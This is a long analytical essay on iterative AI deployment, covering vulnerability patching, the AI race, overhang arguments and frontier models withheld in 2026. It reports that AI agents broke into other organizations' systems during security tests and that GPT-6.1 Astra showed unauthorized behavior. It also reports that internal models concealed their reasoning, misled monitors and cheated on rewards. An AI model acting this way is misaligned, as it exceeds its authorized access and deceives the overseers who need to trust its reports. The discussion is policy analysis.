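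The patch still came out before open models were expected to match the model that had found the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in early July, so Epoch AI's estimate would put an open model of similar ability in early November. The patch came out on October 21, less than three weeks before that. It covered only recent versions of PHP, and Ondřej Surý, a volunteer in the Czech Republic, helped provide updates for older ones. This is at least a partial success for early warning, but a coalition of companies, maintainers and governments took more than two months to fix two flaws.

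In the same week, GitLab and Oracle published fixes for flaws of similar severity. Large technology providers and open-source projects now report 600 critical flaws in a typical month, according to Mother Jones, compared with a couple of dozen a few years ago. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of known flaws, and that he saw no sign of the share rising (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). If 5% of critical flaws were exploited, that would be 30 a month, up from about one. The record so far is better than that, since VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic.

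Daniel also said that criminals used to need two to four months to turn a newly announced flaw into a ready-made tool, and now need hours or days. Most businesses had tested every patch at length because they could not accept any risk of breaking something. Suppose a new patch has a 1% chance of being bad, and a bad patch would cost the company $1 million. Installing it at once has an expected cost of $10,000. If a successful attack would cost $50 million, waiting a week to test the patch makes sense only if the chance of a successful attack that week is below 0.02%. A company can install patches sooner without buying anything, but it has to know that attackers have become faster.

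OpenAI has since proposed a standard procedure based on the PHP response. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes its five stages. The maintainers first confirm and fix a flaw, then tell selected distributors and security companies, then governments, then a wider group of operators, and finally everyone. Telling more people early protects more systems but makes a leak more likely, and OpenAI has asked for advice on how to balance the two.

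### Whether slow diffusion provides the time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not expect most of society to need such emergencies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Products spread slowly because organizations have to change how they work, and because hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to be careful. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. On this view, even a sudden jump in capability would change society gradually, which would give people time to adapt whatever the developers' release policy.

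The Census figures fit this well. If a translator's employer needs years to reorganize around AI, she has more time to adapt than you would expect from the benchmarks. Some harms, such as lost jobs or bad automated decisions, come from adopting AI. The organizations that might cause these harms mostly also decide how quickly to adopt it, and a legislature can slow them down.

The argument is weaker for harms that come from other people's use of AI. A bank that refuses to adopt AI still has to defend itself against criminals who use it, and those criminals don't have to go through a procurement process. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and favor making society more resilient, which is close to Toner's position. But slow diffusion hurts defenders, because security patches have to spread through organizations too. The 358-day half-life of flaws in third-party components is one example,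 since attackers can exploit those flaws until they are fixed.

### Whether small steps make people accept too much

Another objection to iterative deployment is that people may adapt by getting used to danger. Suppose each new model adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of some disaster. People would refuse a model that added ten points at once, but they compare each model with the previous one and accept a one-point increase. After ten releases they have accepted all ten points, even though they have learned nothing along the way that justifies the added risk.

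Without the last condition, the objection would count every change of mind as a mistake, even when people accept a risk because they have learned that it is smaller than they thought. In 2019 OpenAI thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Few people now mind that far stronger models are free to use, partly because experience showed that the fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated.

There is little direct evidence of habituation. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. People had talked about this milestone for decades, yet many at OpenAI found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going". This shows that a gradual approach can make a famous milestone feel ordinary. But a machine's ability to hold a conversation did not in itself put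 anyone in danger, so carrying on as usual may have been the right reaction.

The polls are a little more worrying for defenders of the policy, because the balance between concern and excitement in the US hardly moved while models improved greatly. This could be because people kept adjusting to each new level of risk, or because most of them had not noticed the improvement. Developers provide clearer examples of such adjustment. OpenAI justified releasing both the full GPT-2 and gpt-oss partly by how little each added to what was already available, which is the reasoning that the objection describes.

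A defender can reply that the public had not become numb to AI, because people did not accept everything that happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. By September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. In early October, the New York City Council heard a day of testimony on AI risks, and President Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new federal AI task force, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

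The reply answers the strong claim that small steps make people accept anything. It works less well for dangers that grow without a visible accident, such as dependence on AI systems that nobody can check, and people would be most likely to get used to those. The attention also has to last. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published as its author's own view, predicts that one urgent problem will follow another and that governments will set much of their AI policy amid the "clamor".

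### What prompted the responses of 2026

If officials acted because of accidents, their response is weak evidence that releasing models prepares society. Hawley's investigation clearly followed an accident that happened during an evaluation, not in a product the public was using. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it.

California and New York passed their transparency laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in early 2026, before any of that year's major incidents. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry into the leading AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Several years of publicly released models may have contributed to these responses, along with lobbying and warnings from researchers, though it is hard to say how much.

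The security coalitions and Amodei's call for binding rules had another cause, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months, and his main example was this model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shown what it could do, given it to selected partners and let outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute test it. Sutskever's prediction that governments would act once they saw powerful AI was therefore at least partly right, but they could see it without a public release.

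A defender can fairly answer that officials understood the news about Mythos Preview because they had been using chatbots for three years. Someone who had never seen a language model write code might have dismissed a claim that one could take over a company's network. Public release may have made later warnings easier to believe, even where it did not provide the warning. If so, much of that benefit came from models far weaker than the ones that now worry governments, and the public may not need access to the strongest model for the next warning to work.

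## Whether releasing models speeds up the race

A release shows voters and officials what AI can do, but it also shows rivals and investors, who usually react faster. Premise 5 of the case for iterative deployment is that releasing models gives the public at least as much time to prepare as it takes away. If a series of releases gives the public the equivalent of one extra year to prepare but brings dangerous AI two years closer, the policy has made things worse.

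### How rivals reacted to ChatGPT

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. On December 22, 2022, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) said the company was rapidly expanding its efforts to catch up because chatbots might eventually replace search. According to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, managers declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to develop and release AI products. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he hadn't used the phrase, though Fortune (2023) noted that he didn't deny there had been a code red. *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* (Victor) reported that managers told staff working on Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, to work at "Bard speed".

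In one week of February 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Baidu all announced search chatbots. Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had rushed them to market because of ChatGPT's popularity. Neuron Makers' *Code Red* describes Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google invested $300 million in Anthropic, reportedly for a 10% stake (Fortune, 2023), which would value Anthropic at about $3 billion before it had released a chatbot.

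All this is strong evidence that ChatGPT made rivals release products sooner, but weaker evidence that it made AI itself advance sooner. Microsoft said it had been working on its chatbot since the summer before ChatGPT's release. Three years later, OpenAI declared its own "code red" because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman's memo promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model already beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. Competition may have affected when OpenAI released the model, but OpenAI had largely finished it by then.

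OpenAI's first reasoning models are a better example of a release changing a rival's research. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers at Anthropic onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Reasoning models then drove much of the acceleration in measured capabilities. Anthropic probably learned more from OpenAI's first reasoning models than most ChatGPT users did, since few users chose them before GPT-5.

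### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic could have started the race itself. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that in the summer of 2022 the company finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Anthropic named it Claude and kept it for internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude because it worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. Once ChatGPT was out, he concluded that the race had begun anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" from the wait, but that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic then spent about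 three years catching up with OpenAI.

His estimate is plausible as an upper limit. Anthropic could delay the race only until another company released something similar, which took about three months. But starting a race three months later doesn't necessarily delay its end by as much, because progress also depends on factors such as chip supply. Amodei also has an interest in believing that an expensive decision did some good, although he told Perrigo in 2024 that it was "not totally clear-cut".

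By March 2024, Anthropic had joined the race and was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model. Critics told TIME that building such models adds to competitive pressure, however much safety research the company does. Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

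Helen Toner and her co-authors compared the two companies' choices in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The report is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it broke its word. A company's claim to care about safety is easier to believe when the company gives up sales. The report treats Anthropic's delay as an example and contrasts it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. It also discusses the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and testing.

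Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out. Axios (2023) describes the report as one source of tension between the board and Altman, whom the board dismissed that November and later reinstated. Toner was still arguing for restraint in August 2026, when she welcomed a pause at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The comparison is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about safety, since the delay probably cost it billions of dollars, but it is not evidence that one company's restraint slows the industry. A company can't influence rivals by holding back a model they don't know about, and rivals who do know may see a chance to launch first.

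### The overhang argument

Defenders of early release can accept that it speeds up progress now and still argue that it makes later progress safer. They worry about an overhang, which is unused potential, such as idle computing power or untried techniques, that could later be used all at once. Building and releasing early uses up this potential in small steps, instead of leaving it for what may be one large jump when AI is already dangerous.

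Altman made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI arrives soon but its successors improve gradually. One reason he gave was that an earlier AGI would come with less of a "compute overhang". The world would have fewer powerful chips, so a developer who worked out how to build AGI could not immediately run it at a very large scale.

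Paul Christiano had made a related argument a month earlier, about research rather than products. He had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. RLHF was meant to make AI safer, but it also made AI more useful, and critics said it sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

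He extended this to money. If people hold back spending now, they can increase it more quickly later, so he would much rather have the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. One can express the danger as a ratio:

room for a sudden increase = most that a developer could spend on training ÷ what it already spends

Suppose nobody could raise more than $100 billion for one training run. If dangerous AI first appears in a $1 billion run, a developer could still increase its spending 100-fold, but only tenfold if it first appears in a $10 billion run.

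Christiano's post only partly supports OpenAI. He thought that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF, so a delay would still have gained something. In the comments, he wrote that it was reasonable to think that releasing ChatGPT had been "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He argued that moving faster does less harm than it appears to, and that the other benefits of RLHF research outweigh that harm.

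The overhang argument can fail because it assumes that the most a developer could spend stays fixed, when a successful product makes investors willing to pay more. If releases raise what developers spend from $1 billion to $10 billion, and also raise what they could spend from $100 billion to $1 trillion, there is still room for a 100-fold increase. Dangerous AI would arrive sooner, and the later jump could be just as large.

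Both numbers have probably risen since 2022. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, that frontier models in 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation would cost about $10 billion. Fortune reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. A company without a popular product might not have been able to raise money on this scale.

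Altman's version of the argument is especially hard to reconcile with seeking so much money for computing power. If AGI is safer when the world has fewer chips, a company that pays for many more of them removes one advantage of building AGI early. Altman could reply that the new chips would be in constant use rather than sitting idle, and Christiano's version even favors spending more before AI becomes dangerous. But a developer can quickly move chips from serving customers to training or running a new system. Whether more computing power makes a jump larger therefore depends on how much of it developers could redirect, and on whether they have already tried the techniques that would make the best use of it.

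The AI safety company Conjecture objects to arguments of this kind more generally. It thinks the downsides of speeding up AI are much greater than they may appear, and that a plausible argument for doing so is not enough. This standard is reasonable because a company that profits from moving faster will be more inclined to believe such arguments.

### Whether time later is worth more than time now

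The blogger Scott Alexander examined the same tradeoff in his response to Altman's statement. He first argued that if OpenAI wanted society to adapt to each model, it would wait until people had fully adapted to one before releasing the next. Instead, it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4 when he wrote. He thought nobody believed that society had adapted to any of them.

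Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), then tried to reconstruct better reasons for moving quickly. A careful developer might want to build a lead and use it to slow down later, when there are dangerous systems to study. Early research might use up the easy improvements, so later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. And if a weaker AI did something frightening five years, rather than five months, before the most dangerous systems arrived, governments would have longer to respond.

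All three reasons involve giving up a lot of time now to gain a little more later. Alexander thought this would be a good deal only if three things were true:

- Moving faster now really does produce extra time later.
- A little time later is worth a lot of time now.
- Companies and governments use the extra time well when it comes.

He doubted all of them. Against the first, he pointed out that OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and that other companies had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months. Events since then support him. No model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for long, and a developer that leads by a few weeks or months cannot safely slow down for two years.

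His doubt about the second condition came from alignment researchers, who told him that they already had enough work to do on existing models. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Christiano disagreed, because he expected the great majority of useful safety work to happen with systems much closer to being dangerous. Both views could be right about different kinds of work. It is hard to study how an AI deceives people before any AI can do it, but a legislature can write rules for independent testing years in advance.

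On the third point, Alexander worried that companies would use a lead to sell lucrative products instead of making AI safer. The pauses and withheld models of 2026 are some evidence against this, although they came after accidents and under pressure from officials. They also depended on companies choosing to wait even though rivals could catch up.

### Comparing the time lost with the time gained

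Suppose that without early releases, the first critically dangerous AI would arrive in *T* months. Releasing models brings it forward by *x* months, but improves people's preparation by *y* months' worth, measured by what they would otherwise have achieved in a month. They would then have the equivalent of *T* − *x* + *y* months instead of *T*, so the policy gains time only if

*y* > *x*

Because releases also shorten the time available, people have to prepare faster to make up for it. If a release policy makes preparation faster by a fraction *g*, then *y* = *g*(*T* − *x*), and the policy gains only if

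*g* > *x* ÷ (*T* − *x*)

The table shows how much faster preparation would have to be, for four values of *x*.

| Critical AI brought forward by | If it was 20 years away | If it was 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 16 weeks | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 2 years | 11% | 67% |
| 12 years | 150% | – |

The first two rows come from a debate about ChatGPT in the comments on Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka thought the launch had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it added about $10 billion to investment in AI, a total he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted an increase of that size and guessed that, all things considered, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards building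 AGI.

Both estimates are informal guesses from early 2023, before much of the investment that followed ChatGPT. They also depend on how much companies were already spending. Another commenter thought the major companies would spend only about $50 billion that year, so an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase.

The 12-year figure in the last row is a poor measure of *x*, because a release can change a forecast by revealing progress that has already happened, without bringing superintelligence any closer. The figure comes from Alexander, who noted that Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 within roughly a year. That left eight years to prepare instead of twenty, so people would have to work two and a half times as fast. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

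Christiano thought that without ChatGPT, people would still have realized how good language models were, probably when GPT-4 came out three and a half months later. On this view, ChatGPT could not have brought the race forward by much more than that. This is a fair defense of the ChatGPT launch but a weak one of OpenAI's release policy, because GPT-4 was also an OpenAI release. The policy's total effect on the race could be far larger than that of any one model.

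The same reasoning also reduces *y*. If a rival would have released a similar chatbot three months later, the developer's release brought the public's warning forward by only three months. A developer that says its releases did little to speed up the race, because others would have released anyway, cannot consistently take full credit for alerting the public.

The overhang argument adds another possible gain. If early release makes the later, dangerous stage *z* months longer, and each of those months is worth *w* ordinary ones, the condition becomes *y* + *wz* > *x*. For example, releases might bring dangerous AI forward by a year, make that stage two months longer, and do nothing else to help people prepare. Each extra month would then have to be worth more than six ordinary ones. Nobody has observed the dangerous stage, so *w* and *z* are even more uncertain than *x*.

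There is some evidence that *y* is above zero. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the possibility of catastrophic risks from AI, and Amodei testified about them to US senators in July 2023. But investors and rivals responded to it sooner. Google declared its code red within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft announced its chatbot within ten weeks, while the EU's rules for general-purpose models took more than two and a half years.

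Nobody has converted responses like these into months of preparation. To do that, researchers would need to know how much lawmakers, employers and security teams would have done if they had only read about AI that they could not use. They might learn something about this by comparing countries that got access to the same models at different times. But they would learn little about *x* this way, because developers everywhere can react to a release in any one country.

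## When the strongest models are withheld from the public

A developer that worries about what rivals or criminals will do with a new model can withhold it from everyone. The leading laboratories did this repeatedly in 2026. They cited safety, but withholding models strained the policy of iterative deployment, which depends on the public seeing each model before the next one arrives.

### From Mythos Preview to Anthropic's pause

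Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's critical commentary from Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

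In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complained that Anthropic had merely "tacked some guardrails on" and then sold the model to anyone who could pay. He compared this to GPT-2 and noted that several people behind OpenAI's 2019 announcement, including Amodei, had since moved to Anthropic. But a temporary delay is supposed to end, so a later release doesn't prove that the caution was insincere. Adding guardrails is also a sensible use of the delay. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model's cyber abilities itself, so the warning was more than publicity.

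OpenAI staggered its next major release, GPT-5.6, over June and July because the US government asked it to. The model reached the general public in early July.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI had paused training on it for a little over two weeks before giving it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The public version therefore refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A hospital network engineer who tried Astra that month could have learned a lot about how well AI now does mathematics, but little about the cyberattacks she might soon face.

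On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 to the public, but the series continued with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

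Anthropic went further by pausing the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei disclosed on November 30 in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company did so because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Amodei set no end date, and the pause is to last until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse.

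Several news reports conflated the release pause with other measures in the same essay. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had also moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Those two steps slow the company's own work, while the release pause limits what everyone else can use and does not by itself slow that work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

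The pause had not yet deprived the public of much. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, on November 9. Other companies were still releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical commentary on the essay, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18.

These decisions did not clearly break with iterative deployment. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, and Mowshowitz had argued that the policy is good only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. A limited release still lets the developer learn from real use, but it does far less to help the public adjust, because most people are not among the partners given access.

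### What Axios reported about unreleased models

On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that many of their employees considered too powerful to release safely. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. These people described an argument inside the companies over whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

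One of the sources' two main worries was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, because more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. The other was that the most advanced internal models had begun to conceal their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources said these systems had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*).

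An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was expensive.

It is hard to judge from this how far ahead the internal models are. Business Today's *Stop training new models* repeats the claim that they are "far more capable" than the public ones, but that phrase doesn't measure the gap, and people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of the staff. But more than two dozen sources is a lot, and neither company denied the gap in its quoted reply. Anthropic's disclosure six days later that it had paused general release also makes part of the story more credible.

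Many people have learned to read a model's written reasoning to see where it went wrong. If the account of concealed reasoning is right, this would be much less useful with a model that hides its actual reasoning, and nobody could discover that by using a public model that doesn't.

### Why the gap grows when progress speeds up

Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, suggested in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That would widen the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. The gap can also widen when a developer waits no longer than before to release its models.

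Suppose that the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling at a regular rate. If the public gets each model some months after the staff do, then

gap = 2^(months of delay ÷ months per doubling)

The table shows how many times longer the internal model's tasks would be.

| Time per doubling | Delay of 4 months | Delay of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |
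| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

The gap between internal and public models may already be widening. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and in November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI caused much of the speedup, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that meant ability doubled every two months instead of every four, a model released to the public four months late would have a quarter of the internal model's ability instead of half.

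Long waits are not new. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. At the average rate since 2019, time horizons would have slightly more than doubled in those seven months. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, in which they would have doubled at the recent rate. So the public was about equally far behind in both cases, although the second wait was little more than half as long. (The comparison is rough, because the seven months for GPT-4 include the later stages of its training.)

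Patel also expects the wait to get longer. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks like designing slides, which its own researchers don't need. This work distracts from building the next model. He also thinks releases could become very unpopular once each one threatens another group of workers, and that a company could avoid the backlash by using its models behind closed doors. The company would also stand to earn more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling current models for longer.

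These are plausible incentives, but companies also need revenue to pay for computing power, and investors like to see products. Both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the month before Patel wrote. His forecast is about what happens once AI does much more of the research, so those releases are only weak evidence against it.

A constant delay would not by itself make releases look more sudden, because the public would see the same series of steps as the staff, just later. The jump comes when the developer ends the delay and releases its newest model. Suppose a company's models double their time horizon every two months, and it normally releases each one. If it pauses for eight months and then releases its newest model, the public sees a 16-fold increase in one day instead of four doublings over eight months. The public gets that model on the same date as it would have without the pause,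 but with no practice using the models in between.

The company could soften this by releasing its older models first, a few weeks apart. This staged release of existing systems would make the public wait longer for the strongest model, and a company whose rivals are selling something better is unlikely to do it voluntarily.

### Two kinds of waiting period

Amodei and Patel both want to make developers wait before using a new model to build a stronger one. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He wrote that today's models can't do this without human involvement, but may soon be able to. He compared a waiting period to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. It would give people time to study each model before it is used to build the next one.

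| | Anthropic's own trial | Amodei's proposed law | Patel's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | At least 90 days |
| Must the public have the model meanwhile? | No | No | Yes |
| Who has to wait | Anthropic | Frontier developers | The whole industry |

The wait matters most if AI makes development much faster. If each model had to help build the next, then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting)

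If a model takes 60 days to build, a 14-day wait allows about five generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about two and a half. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the 14-day wait would allow 15 generations a year, but the 90-day wait would still allow fewer than four. Real development would not slow this much, because staff could keep using older models during the wait. Still, the calculation explains why Amodei wants the law to be much stricter than his own company's rule.

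Under Amodei's version, the developer can keep the model private for the whole period. Regulators and outside evaluators would know about it, since he also wants mandatory testing and risk assessments that cover models used only internally, as Scripps News reports, but voters and employers might not. Under Patel's version, voters and employers could try the model during that period. He says public access would also help developers improve alignment, prevent a dangerous concentration of power in the leading company, and weaken the AI race.

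The two rules would have very different effects in Anthropic's current situation. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets it start using a model for research after two weeks, even if it withholds the model from the public indefinitely. Under Patel's rule, a model that Anthropic considered too easy to misuse could not help build a successor until the company had fixed the problem and then kept the model on sale for three months. If good safeguards took a year to develop, the rule would almost amount to a pause on using AI to improve AI.

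That would put a company acting alone at a serious competitive disadvantage. According to WPXI, Amodei called even a six-week delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Ninety days is a quarter to a half of a 6-to-12-month lead, and Patel's rule would apply to every new generation of models.

Patel's rule would be easier to check, at least in part, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company observes its 14 days, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt. It adds that outsiders had never seen the original date for the delayed training run. It accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus in October,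 where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Even so, people may not learn much from a model on public sale. Patel would let companies add filters against bioweapons and cyberattacks, and he thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse to help with frontier AI research too, so that foreign rivals could not use them to catch up. Those are some of the abilities that people most need to know about. The public would get something like the September version of Astra, which is useful for judging AI's general ability but not its most dangerous skills.

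In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks it does not go far enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. On that view, whether anyone is building the next model matters more than whether the public has the current one for 90 days.

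### Whether a model can be unsafe for the public but safe for research

Patel's main argument against withholding is that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less to build its successor. He compares keeping such a model for internal use to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. Filters that miss a user trying to make a bioweapon would probably also miss a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data. He concludes that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before using a model for research.

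This is only partly right, because a model can be dangerous in two ways. It might help a malicious person, or it might do harm on its own. The first danger depends heavily on who uses the model. Suppose one person in a million would try to build a weapon with AI. Among 100 million users, about 100 would try, while a company with 5,000 employees would almost certainly have no such person. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be fairly safe inside the company but disastrous outside it. The company also knows who its staff are and has time to investigate a suspicious request, which on a public service would be one of thousands.

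Patel's argument is strong on the second danger, which doesn't depend on malicious users. According to KTVU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organizations during security tests. Anthropic found its three cases only after reviewing 141,000 test runs. No member of the public had misused a product in any of these cases, so keeping the models off the market would not have prevented them. OpenAI also reported in July that using a model internally had revealed failures that its tests had missed.

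The reason for withholding a model therefore matters. Anthropic gave misuse as its reason in November, and a company can reasonably withhold a model from the public to prevent misuse while its own staff use it. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorized behavior. If a company kept using such a model to develop its successor, Patel's objection would apply in full. Anthropic appears to accept at least some of this, since it also delayed the full internal deployment of one model.

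### What withholding does to the case for gradual release

Withholding models doesn't by itself make the transition more gradual. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes restrictions on how companies develop AI from longer delays before public release, and points out that the delays don't slow the growth of capabilities. If internal models are already doing much of the research on their successors, the most important part of the transition could happen before the public sees any of it.

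Withholding the strongest models also makes each public model a worse guide to what comes next. Somebody planning around Fable 5.2 is trying to guess what the next model will be like, when that model and the one after it may already exist. The public's forecasts were several years behind the experts' even when the best models were on sale.

The effect of withholding a model on adaptation varies by group. Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between a clear warning and wide availability, so an announced limited release can lengthen it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave network defenders about two months' warning before the public release, and the partners could start repairs immediately. If Anthropic had said nothing until June, the buffer would have been close to zero for everyone except those partners.

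Workers face a different tradeoff. Withholding a model gives a translator more time in her job, because her employer can't buy the model to replace her. But she also can't see what the model can do, and may spend that time training for work it already does well. Business Today reports that the companies were considering access through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications instead of a full release. Her employer might then be able to use a powerful model that she couldn't try herself.

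The best argument for withholding comes from the race with China, because Chinese developers learn from American models in several ways, including distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, their rivals would have less to learn from, and the real lead might stay the same or even grow.

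These are one analyst's estimates, and they include other channels, such as stolen secrets and published research, that delaying a release wouldn't close. But they create a problem for Patel's proposal. Even if a model refuses to do AI research, competitors can copy it through its answers to ordinary questions, so every competitor could learn from it during the 90 days of public use. The rule could slow the leading company while helping those behind it. Patel might accept this, since he regards the leader's growing power as a danger in itself.

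### Whether an announcement can replace use

A company that withholds a model can still tell people what the model has done. The 2026 announcements about mathematics are a good test of how well this prepares the public, because people can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

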